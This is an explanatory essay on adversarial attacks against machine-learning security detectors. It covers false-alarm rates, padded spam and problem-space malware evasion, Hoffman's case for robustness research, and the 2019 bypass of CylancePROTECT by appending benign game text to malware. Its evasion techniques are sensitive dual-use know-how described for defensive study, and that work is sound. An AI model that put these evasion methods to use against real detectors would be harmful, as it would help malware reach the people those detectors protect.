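# Adversarial machine learning as a research priority for cyber defence

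## How machine-learning detectors work and how they can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. In cyber defence, the system under attack is usually a detector, a model that scores a file, message, web page or network flow (the record of one connection between two computers) as malicious or benign and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Companies use detectors because they have too many messages and files for people to check. But the people who write malware and spam can often find out what gets through, and they change their work accordingly. Researchers define robustness as how well a detector keeps working when someone changes its inputs or training data to fool it.

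Detectors have four main uses. Malware detectors examine programs and documents, either by reading the file or by recording what it does when it runs. Spam filters look for unwanted bulk mail. Phishing detectors look for messages and web pages that imitate a bank or a login screen to collect passwords. Network intrusion detectors examine traffic for signs that someone has broken in or is trying to.

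### From a file to an alarm

A model computes with numbers, so the first step is to turn the item into a list of them, called features. For a spam filter, the features may record which words occur in the message. For a network flow, they may be its duration and the amount of data sent each way. Programs need a longer list. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of more than 3.2 million files for testing malware detectors, represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, how random its bytes look, whether it contains any of 76 telltale strings or patterns, details of its digital signature, and 88 entries for errors and warnings that arise when software tries to read its structure.

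The second step is training. Joyce and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did in a new scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They used 52 weeks of these files to train a classifier made of several hundred small decision trees. Each tree makes a series of comparisons on a file's features and adds a small positive or negative amount to the file's malice score.

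Someone must then choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files, so engineers report both the detection rate (the share of malicious items flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged). On files from the following 12 weeks, Joyce and colleagues' classifier caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

That figure describes ordinary malware. The collection also holds 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, and the same kind of classifier did much worse on these. The share of its alarms that were correct, averaged over all thresholds, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test files to 0.57 on the evasive ones, where 1 is a perfect score. Part of this drop occurred because the evasive files made up only a small part of their test set, and this measure falls when targets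 are rare. But the evasive files were also harder to detect, since the classifier scored 0.90 on 2,709 files from malware families not in its training data, which were even rarer among the same 303,000 benign files.

### Why false alarms limit every design

Suppose a company's detector examines one million files a day and one in a thousand is malicious. There are then 1,000 malicious files and 999,000 benign ones. A detector with the rates just quoted finds 945 of the malicious files, which sounds good, and raises 9,990 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

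share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*. The table uses a detection rate of 94.48% throughout, which overstates performance at stricter thresholds because they also let more malware through.

| False positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 945 | 9,990 | 8.6% |
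| 0.1% | 945 | 999 | 48.6% |
| 0.01% | 945 | 100 | 90.4% |

Laboratory results tend to hide this, because researchers usually test on collections in which malware is common. In *Bytes to Threats* (2026), a new detector that reads a file's raw bytes reached 98.35% accuracy with a false positive rate of 1.94%. More than half of its 30,233 test files were malware, so over 98% of its alarms were correct. At the company above, the same detector would raise some 19,400 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in twenty would be real. Large language models have the same problem. In *Trident* (2026), a language model that judged files on its own had a false positive rate of 8.8%, while a set of rules about program behaviour never exceeded 3.5% in any month. Even a 3.5% rate would mean roughly 35,000 false alarms a day at a million files.

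In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson had no studies of security staff to draw on, but he cited research on operators in power stations and paper mills, and concluded that most people would lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false.

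The tolerable number of false alarms depends on who has to review them. PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, began a trial of automatic malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false positives. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested a malicious-package detector at two thresholds. The threshold for PyPI was set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and over 37 days the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms a day. The threshold for a large company, which needed to check only the 1,596 packages it had adopted, allowed a rate of 10%, and this gave its security team 1.24 false alarms a day to review. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the false positive rates of existing PyPI detectors at 15–30%, far above the 0.1% target.

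A fix that makes a detector harder to fool but raises its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would give the imaginary company another thousand false alarms every day. Lowering the detection threshold also produces more false alarms, so a defender can seldom counter an attack that way alone.

### A spam filter worked by hand

A small example shows both the attack and the difficulty of answering it. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), point out that naive Bayes, then the most popular kind of spam filter, comes down to a list of word weights and a threshold. The weight of a word is the logarithm of a ratio: how often the word occurs in spam, divided by how often it occurs in legitimate mail. Words typical of spam get positive weights and words typical of ordinary mail get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks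 it if the total exceeds the threshold. ("Naive" refers to the assumption that words occur independently of one another, which is false but convenient.)

In this example, a spam filter has invented weights and a threshold of 3.0. A weight of +2.1 for "prize" means the word is about eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, while −0.9 for "meeting" means that word is about two and a half times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The spammer first sends "Claim your free prize now", then sends the same line with four ordinary words underneath.

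| Word | Original message | Padded message |
|---|---|---|
| claim | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| your | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| free | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| prize | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| now | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| meeting | absent | −0.9 |
| attached | absent | −0.7 |
| Thursday | absent | −0.6 |
| regards | absent | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **5.3 (blocked)** | **2.6 (delivered)** |

The offer is intact and a human reader will skip the last line, but the filter counts every word towards the total.

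Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would block the padded message, but it would also block legitimate messages with the same score. For example, a school might write to parents, "Free prize draw Thursday, regards". If "draw" has a weight of zero, the total is 1.6 + 2.1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.6, the same as the padded spam, so no threshold can separate the two. The spammer can also add a fifth word to lower the score further.

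### Filtering as a game

Spammers were already using such tricks when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) described the problem mathematically, as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner loses something with each error, and far more from blocking a legitimate message than from delivering spam. The spammer gains from each spam delivered, but changing the message reduces that gain because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. The spammer's best move is therefore to find the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery.

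The researchers then worked out how the filter should best respond. When a message looks innocent, the improved filter also identifies which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into that text, and adds their probability to the evidence for spam. They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, letting the spammer add up to 20 words. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all of them after it. The improved filter missed 93 of the attacked messages and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

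The recovery is impressive, but it assumes that the filter has access to the spammer's costs and that the spammer responds optimally to the original filter, which has since been replaced. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, it never settled. Words that spammers had used heavily came to look suspicious, so spammers dropped them. The same words then looked innocent and became useful to spammers again.

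A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows everything about the filter, and asked how much an attacker could learn just by sending items to a classifier and noting the answers. They supposed that the attacker has an ideal message in mind and wants the version closest to it that the classifier will pass. For linear classifiers like the one in the table, they proved that the attacker can get close to this version without full knowledge of the filter, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that works. If features are simply present or absent, even working out whether each one counts for or against a message is computationally intractable in general, but the attacker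 can still find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

Lowd and Meek also measured the effect on real mail. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which has the same form but chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam did work, and with the best public word list it took 112 of them against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. An attacker who could send some 60,000 to 70,000 test messages needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against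 maximum entropy.

The maximum entropy filter was better by the usual standard, missing 31% fewer spam messages when nobody was attacking it. Its accuracy came with some very large weights, and attackers look for large negative weights. The researchers had fixed the false positive rate at 10%, which is very high. When they tried 5%, the filters became easier to fool, because a filter that must block less legitimate mail also lets more disguised spam through.

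Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective way to repair the spam filters. Under the strongest attacks, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After training on correctly labelled attack messages, both filters performed about as well as before. However, the experiment did not let the attackers respond to the retrained filters, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

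### Kinds of attack and what the attacker knows

The padded message is an evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves the trained detector unchanged and alters a malicious item so that the detector passes it as benign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data from which the detector learns, so the detector is already faulty when the malicious item arrives. In *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, the National Academies' record of a 2019 workshop, the computer scientist Wenke Lee described how his team fooled a detector of network worms by sending fake traffic alongside the real attack, so that the model learned from misleading examples. Spam filters that train on incoming mail can be poisoned in the same way. A backdoor is a narrower poisoning attack. It makes the detector pass any item that contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, but the detector otherwise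 behaves normally.

Older writing on spam uses these words loosely. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), for example, uses "poisoning" for both padding messages and corrupting a filter's training. The distinction matters to defenders because retraining on recent mail helps against padding but also gives attackers an opportunity to corrupt the training data.

Model extraction means building a working copy of a detector from its outputs. It does no harm by itself, but it helps an attacker prepare for evasion, since the attacker can test the copy as often as needed without anyone noticing. The copy is one kind of surrogate model, which is an attacker's own model that resembles the target. Attackers can also train a surrogate on public data. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the attack on the surrogate and then uses it on the real detector. This works because models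 that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The simulated spammer in the repeated game of 2004 already used this idea. In every round, it trained a fresh naive Bayes filter on the real filter's decisions and planned the next attack against that copy. The copies performed almost as well as the originals.

Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's parameters, which in the spam example means the whole table of weights and the threshold. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and must infer what matters from the detector's answers or from a surrogate. The answers available vary, since some detectors return an exact score, some return only a verdict, and some give outsiders no answer at all. Lowd and Meek found that access to answers makes evasion easier, with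 an attacker needing 112 words without any test messages but only 29 with many thousands. Unlike the spammer in the 2004 experiment, an adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. The US standards institute NIST publishes a more detailed taxonomy, but these distinctions cover most published attacks on detectors.

### Why a changed program must still run

The attacks described so far change numbers, but a real attacker has to change an object, such as a working program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the problem space, which is the set of real objects, from the feature space, which is the set of number lists that the model computes from them. A feature mapping φ turns each object *z* into its list *x* = φ(*z*). An attacker who has the model's parameters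 can often use a routine calculation to find a list *x*′ that the detector would accept as harmless. Finding a program *z*′ with those features is harder because φ generally has no inverse. Many programs may share one list, and some lists belong to no possible program.

The gap between changing a feature and changing the object itself is small for a spam filter that counts words, since adding "meeting" to the word list and adding it to the message are nearly the same act. The gap is wide for software because code inserted to change one feature also changes others, and these side effects may push the score back up. Pierazzi and colleagues name four conditions that a realistic attack must meet. The attacker must have a practical way to make the change. The altered program must still do what it did before. Researchers check this by running tests, because no general procedure can decide whether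 two programs are equivalent. The change must survive any cleaning the defender does before scoring, such as removing code that never runs. The result should also look plausible to a person who inspects it.

Many published attacks ignore these conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues found roughly 40 papers about malware among more than 1,600 on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years, and many of those 40 worked only in the feature space. Such papers show that a model has a weakness, but not that a working program can exploit it. The conditions are demanding but can be met. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 Android apps, the researchers met all four and evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a version hardened against evasion, taking minutes per app.

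Much of the theory in this field comes from image recognition, where researchers found that tiny changes to a picture can make a model mistake a truck for a dog. That work applies only partly to security because malware, unlike a truck, changes in response to the classifier. When a malware author sees that a file no longer gets through, they write another. Dalvi and colleagues observed that methods for coping with ordinary change over time are therefore not enough, because they allow for drift in the data but not for drift that depends on the classifier.

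The other difference is that an attacker can change a program more freely than an image. In image research, an attack normally counts only if a person would still see the same picture, which limits the size of the change. Programs have no such limit, because users never look at the bytes and the attacker may rewrite or enlarge the file as long as it still does its job. At the National Academies workshop, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik reported that his group had looked for features of malicious PDF files that cannot change without disabling the attack, and had found only 8 among the roughly 6,000 features in one detector. The plausibility condition restrains the attacker somewhat, since an altered file may look odd to an analyst, but with a million files a day, analysts mostly examine those a detector has already flagged.

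## The argument for making robust detectors a research priority

Attacks on detectors would matter less if people could check every file, or if defenders could easily repair a detector that someone had fooled. Wyatt Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, argues that neither is realistic. Hoffman wrote for policymakers as a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. He does not number his premises, but the argument has seven:

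1. Attacks are growing in number and speed, so defenders need detectors that work without constant human supervision.
2. Detectors rely on correlations in data, and attackers can imitate the patterns that a detector associates with benign items.
3. Attackers can test their work against detectors again and again, and they learn from one another's successes and failures.
4. An input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task.
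5. Defenders share data, software and vendors, which can spread one weakness to many networks.
6. Making a detector more robust often makes it less accurate.
7. This problem hampers attackers much less, because they often need a tool that works only once.

Hoffman concludes that governments should support research into detectors that keep working under sustained attack, and he adds four policy recommendations. He concedes that security companies have more immediate problems, such as finding enough training data. But he worries that early design choices are hard to undo, as happened with the internet, whose builders put openness and efficiency ahead of security.

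Most of these premises are empirical. The need for automation also depends on a forecast about future attacks, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy is partly mathematical. The argument depends most on that conflict, because if it didn't exist, defenders could harden their detectors without losing accuracy.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

A model uses any pattern that improves its predictions, even an accidental one. Hoffman's example is an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Developers can train it to ignore snow, so that an attacker gains nothing by adding some. But the snow was a useful clue, so the retrained model makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

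Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and the theorem is Hoffman's main source for the trade-off. They imagine items of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each item has one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, which are random numbers that average slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1. One weak feature is almost useless, but the random errors cancel when a classifier averages thousands. With 10,000 weak features that lean towards the correct side by 0.03 each, the average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

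Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by 0.06. The strong feature is still close to +1 or −1, so the change barely affects it. But the attacker can make the weak features of a +1 item look exactly like those of a −1 item, and the averaging classifier is then right less than 1% of the time.

No other classifier can avoid the problem. An attacked +1 item usually has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An ordinary −1 item looks the same on the one occasion in 20 when its strong feature is wrong. A classifier that trusts the weak features gets the ordinary item right and the attacked one wrong, and a classifier that trusts the strong feature does the reverse. If *p* is the reliability of the strong feature, then

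accuracy under attack ≤ *p* / (1 − *p*) × error rate on ordinary items.

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier's accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times its error rate on ordinary items. A classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary items can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is at least 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate under attack. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy both on ordinary items and under attack.

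The example is artificial, but malware detectors show a similar pattern. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compared models trained on EMBER, the predecessor of the feature list described earlier, with models trained on hand-picked features. Every malicious file in the test evaded one simple detector that used EMBER. The same kind of detector had a robustness score of 93.5% with the hand-picked features. A long list of features gives the detector more information, but it also includes more fragile features that attackers can manipulate.

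### Missing ordinary attacks or disguised ones

In many uses of machine learning, a developer can reasonably expect that nobody will attack. Hoffman borrows an example from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which one self-driving system crashes once in a million miles and another, which is harder to fool, crashes once in 100,000. If attacks are unlikely, the first is the better choice. Malware detectors are different because everything they look for comes from an attacker. Some attackers disguise their files to fool the model and others do not, so a security team has to decide whether it would rather miss disguised malware or undisguised malware.

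Suppose that the company from the previous section, with its million files a day, 1,000 of them malicious, must choose between two detectors with the same false positive rate. The accurate detector catches 99% of ordinary malware but only 10% of disguised malware. The robust detector catches 95% of ordinary malware and 80% of disguised malware. These rates are invented.

| Share of malware that is disguised | Files the accurate detector misses each day | Files the robust detector misses each day |
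|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28 | 53 |
| 5% | 55 | 58 |
| 20% | 188 | 80 |

The robust detector misses fewer files once disguised malware exceeds about 5.4% of the total. But the company cannot treat the share of disguised malware as fixed, since installing the accurate detector gives attackers more reason to disguise their files. Some missed files also do more harm than others. Hoffman warns that a vendor facing mostly opportunistic criminals may tune its detector in a way that exposes a government customer to a targeted attack.

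Experiments by Novo and Morla, which Hoffman cites, showed the same trade-off in detecting traffic between malware and the servers that control it. They trained a detector on examples altered to fool it, with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. The detector became better at spotting disguised traffic but worse at spotting ordinary malware traffic.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found a larger effect in Android malware. They used 224,965 apps from Google's store and updated each detector every month. Their best detector scored 48.1 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real. A monotone version, whose malice score can never fall when someone adds content to an app, reached only 38.4. By adding benign code, an attacker who knew everything about the first detector could disguise about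 96.5% of the malware it caught. The same attack never worked on the monotone version. When the researchers disguised all the malware and let the detectors learn from it each month, the first detector's F1 fell to 36.7, slightly below the monotone version's unchanged 38.4. Which detector was better therefore depended on whether anyone was attacking, although the test did not cover attackers who remove or rewrite suspicious code.

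### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the trade-off might come from the data, in which case better training could not remove it. According to the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), Rao, an IBM researcher, similarly told a 2018 workshop that developers would have to give up some accuracy to gain robustness.

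Models hardened against attack are usually less accurate on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers hardened by adversarial training with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered pictures, the hardened models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. These figures cover only images, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a security detector would lose. They also do not show that the loss is inevitable, since every developer may have used inadequate methods.

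In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness "is not inherent" and blamed current training methods. In four standard image collections, they found that pictures of different classes were at least three times as far apart as the largest change researchers usually allow an attacker, apart from a few noisy or duplicate images. They proved that when classes are this well separated, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. It assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member, and a small change cannot bring a picture close enough to the wrong class to alter the answer.

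Their proof shows that a good classifier exists, but training may still fail to find it. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a case in which one tiny feature always reveals the right answer. This makes an accurate classifier easy to learn, but an attacker can erase the feature with an equally small change. The larger features also determine the answer, but through an arbitrary rule that a model can learn only by seeing a large share of all possible combinations. The training data needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of features, and a classifier trained on too little does barely better than chance under attack. They also found that more training data reliably improved robustness on real images.

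A recent theorem is more encouraging. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers training that can choose from all possible classifiers. It proves that, under certain conditions on the data, protecting against changes of size ε moves the boundary between classes by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth. Large losses of accuracy would then come from models that are too simple. But the guarantee for real, finite data again requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, and malware detectors use thousands of features.

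Researchers have not settled whether the trade-off is fundamental. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still calls it fundamental, citing limits proved for linear models. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several competing explanations and partial remedies, including extra unlabelled data.

These theorems assume that the attacker makes small changes, so they apply only loosely to malware, whose writers face no such limit. Still, the evidence from malware suggests that much of the performance lost in making a detector robust depends on its design. Herzog and colleagues found that monotone versions of three older detectors lost between 23% and 65% of their F1, while the new design lost 20%. In *EXE-Bench* (2026), a ranking of Windows malware detectors, a decision-tree model that used extracted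 features was the most robust, narrowly ahead of a neural network that read only the first part of each file. Most of the other networks that read raw files did badly. Hoffman's premise therefore holds for current detectors, but none of this work shows that every future detector must lose some minimum amount of performance.

### How much defenders rely on automated detectors

Hoffman wants systems that detect and disrupt attacks as they happen, a more ambitious goal than sorting files too numerous for people to check. He quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned that defending against attackers who use AI without using AI oneself is "an invitation to disaster". He admits that such systems are speculative.

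A 2021 companion report from CSET predicted that machine learning would bring defenders only incremental gains and would probably not transform the industry without further breakthroughs. The security researcher Thomas Dullien, whom Hoffman cites, argued that machine learning suits stable problems better than contests with an opponent who keeps changing tactics. Hoffman replies that existing defences are already failing and that attackers will use AI whatever defenders decide.

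By 2026 machine learning was a standard part of antivirus software. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) report in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* that most products advertise several layers of detection. Typically, the software first compares a file with signatures, patterns taken from known malware. A model then examines the file's contents, and a second model judges how the program behaves in an isolated test environment. Vendors keep the details secret, so Ponte and colleagues inferred this design and built their own version. In the configurations that prioritised speed, the model examining file contents decided about 80% of test cases by itself.

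This suggests that a commercial product could depend heavily on one model, but it does not show how heavily any product does, or how much security teams rely on AI for triage (deciding which alarms deserve an analyst's attention).

At the 2018 workshop, Rama Chellappa of the University of Maryland said that many real-world problems with fooled models might disappear if a forensic examiner worked alongside the algorithm. That is plausible where the examiner sees every item, but an analyst who reviews only alarms will not see an attack that evades the detector.

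### Probing and shared weaknesses

Laboratory evidence strongly supports the claim that detectors learn patterns that attackers can imitate, and attackers may need to know little about the detector to do so. Herzog and colleagues simulated an attacker who had no information about the detector and added random pieces of benign apps to malware. Averaged across the non-monotone detectors, this disguised 62% of the malware they had caught. An attacker who could see the detector's score after each change succeeded 90% of the time. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by allowing up to 100 additions per app and calculating the effects from stored feature data. Hoffman also claims that attackers learn from one another, which is plausible, but he does not measure it.

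The evidence that attacks transfer between models is mixed. Attacks transfer in Tsipras and colleagues' example because ordinary training makes every model rely on the same weak features. Hoffman notes that one research team evaded several commercial antivirus products with malware prepared against other models, but another team found such products more resistant. The additional layers in commercial software may explain some of that resistance. In Ponte and colleagues' most thorough system, signatures stopped about 75% of disguised files when the attacker had not planned for signatures and about 25% when the attacker had.

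Defenders share data. The labels in both EMBER2024 and Herzog and colleagues' Android collection come from VirusTotal, so a labelling error by VirusTotal can reach many detectors. Hoffman also describes vendors that update one model with data from all their customers, so events on one network can weaken protection on another. He shows that these connections exist, but gives little evidence that attackers have exploited them.

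### The attacker who needs to succeed only once

A detector must work every day on changing data, but an attacker can discard a hundred failed files and use the one that gets through. If each new version of a file has an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the detector. Hoffman therefore thinks unreliable machine learning handicaps defenders more than attackers.

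Hoffman also gives the best reason to doubt the claim, which is that passing the detector is only one step in an attack. If four more steps remain and each succeeds half the time, the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 63% to 4%. He adds that published attacks on malware classifiers often break the malware or trigger another defence, which is why vendors who use several layers of defence have not regarded them as a serious threat.

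How much the extra layers help depends on how defenders connect them. Ponte and colleagues' most robust system tested the behaviour of nearly every program that the earlier layers had not flagged, but it averaged more than four seconds per file. Faster versions skipped this test when the model that examined file contents classified a file as harmless with high confidence. In the faster version that took the least time to train, an attacker who fooled that one model could often get past the whole system. Meeting Hoffman's demand for defence at machine speed can therefore create the weakness he fears.

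This does not mean that AI favours attackers overall. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found no single answer to whether AI will make attack or defence dominant, because both sides have too many different goals and methods. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's 2026 article *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will benefit in the short term and defenders in the long term, partly because AI is improving detection.

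Even if all seven premises are true, defenders might do better to redesign the system around a detector than to harden the detector. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that giving up accuracy may be unnecessary where other design choices can remove the risk, and attackers who have simpler ways in may not try to fool a model. Hoffman also wants detectors to work alongside other defences. His case for research is strongest where one model makes most of the decisions and no slower check follows.

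## Cylance's antivirus and detectors that ignore added content

In July 2019, two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that they could get most malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, by adding harmless content to each file. Cylance, which BlackBerry owned, had built the product around a machine-learning model. Hoffman's case for research is strongest when one model makes most of the decisions, and CylancePROTECT came close to that. The attack worked like the padded spam message, and it drew attention to a defence that researchers had proposed a year earlier, a detector that does not count harmless content in a file's favour.

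### How the product mistook malware for a game

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a model that turned each Windows program into about 7,000 features. A small neural network combined these into a score from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most benign. Many of the features depended on which pieces of text the file contained. The product also had a list of a few dozen kinds of program to treat as exceptions regardless of their score, including a popular video game.

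The researchers guessed that the vendor had added the exceptions to stop false alarms, and that later training had taught the network to treat text from these programs as strong evidence that a file was safe. They could not confirm this because they had no access to the vendor's training records. But as they predicted, adding text from the game to a well-known password-stealing tool raised its score from −852 to +999. The tool still worked, because the added text played no part in running it.

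They then tried ten kinds of malware that the Center for Internet Security had listed as the most common in May 2019, and reported success with all ten. In a larger test on 384 malicious files from online repositories, the product accepted 340 (88.54%) as benign. The average score was about 750. The researchers also ran some of their altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing else in the product stopped them. The 384 files were not a random sample of the malware that customers encounter, so the rate in practice could have been higher or lower.

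This was close to a white-box attack, because the vendor shipped the model with the product and the researchers could study it and score files on their own computers. The attack required little expertise in machine learning, which the two researchers said they lacked. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the analysis, attack and write-up took about a week.

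### The vendor's reply and repair

BlackBerry (2019) first confirmed that the problem could let malware past "the anti-malware component of the product". On 21 July, three days after Skylight published, BlackBerry disputed the researchers' description of the attack as a "universal bypass". It now said the technique defeated one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The product also had separate controls on memory, scripts and attached devices.

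The two sides also disagreed about the success rate. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about software flaws, reported both figures in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory published on 1 August. The researchers' rate was about 85%, and the vendor's, from internal tests, was 50%. The advisory adds that an attacker would need little effort either way.

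To repair the flaw, BlackBerry added checks to the software that extracts features, so that the product could detect tampering and keep it from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry applied the repair to its cloud service first and sent it to customers' computers over the following days.

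The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but it did not expect an easy solution to the underlying weakness. It inferred from attacks on image models that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder. However, *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) had already cited some evidence, from three research teams that fooled a Windows malware detector by adding content.

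BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to attack the repaired business edition. SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's technique and some others. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), published on 6 September, reports that the machine-learning features detected every altered file. It doesn't give the number of files or the false positive rate. The next day Skylight Cyber wrote that the attack still worked on the home edition and that its researchers had been unable to check the business edition, so the two reports are compatible.

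The researchers had not warned the vendor before publishing, and told SearchSecurity that they did not consider the problem a software vulnerability. BlackBerry responded by urging researchers to contact it directly. A patch can close an ordinary software flaw, but here the vendor had to change what the model had learned, and nobody could rule out that another kind of benign content would have the same effect.

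### A score that added content cannot lower

A monotone classifier rules out the whole class of attack. Write *x* ≤ *x*′ when every feature in the list *x*′ is at least as large as the same feature in *x*. If the features record which items are present, this means that *x*′ contains everything in *x* and possibly more. A detector *f* is monotone if

*x* ≤ *x*′ implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′).

Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *t*, and it catches a malicious file *x*, so *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*. After any addition, the modified file *x*′ satisfies *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*, so the detector still catches it. This holds no matter how much the attacker adds or knows.

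The toy spam filter becomes monotone if its negative weights are set to zero. "Meeting", "attached", "Thursday" and "regards" then count for nothing.

| Message | Score with the original weights | Score without negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spam: "Claim your free prize now" | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| The same spam with four ordinary words added | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Shorter spam: "Claim your prize now" | 3.7 | 3.7 |
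| School: "Free prize draw Thursday, regards" | 2.6 | 3.7 |

At the old threshold of 3.0, the new filter blocks the padded spam, but it also blocks the school's message. Raising the threshold to 4.0 would let the school's message through, but also the shorter spam, which the original filter blocked. These two messages now have the same score because the new filter doesn't count the words that marked the school's message as harmless.

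Retraining could produce better positive weights, which might separate these two messages, but some errors would remain whatever the weights. If an employee forwards the whole spam message to the IT department to ask whether it is genuine, the employee's email contains every word of the spam, so a monotone filter that blocks the spam must also block that email.

### Building monotone detectors

In a linear model such as the spam filter, the score is a weighted sum of features that are never negative, so forbidding negative weights is enough to stop added content from lowering the score. Fleshman and colleagues did this by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Benign features still helped set the threshold during training, but they had no effect on a new file's score.

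In a decision tree, each comparison sends a file down one of two branches. To make the tree monotone, the branch for the larger feature value must never lead to a lower score than the other branch. The training software can enforce this by setting upper and lower limits on the scores in each branch and passing those limits down to the branches below. A boosted-tree detector, which adds up the scores of many such trees, is also monotone because none of those scores can fall when a feature value rises.

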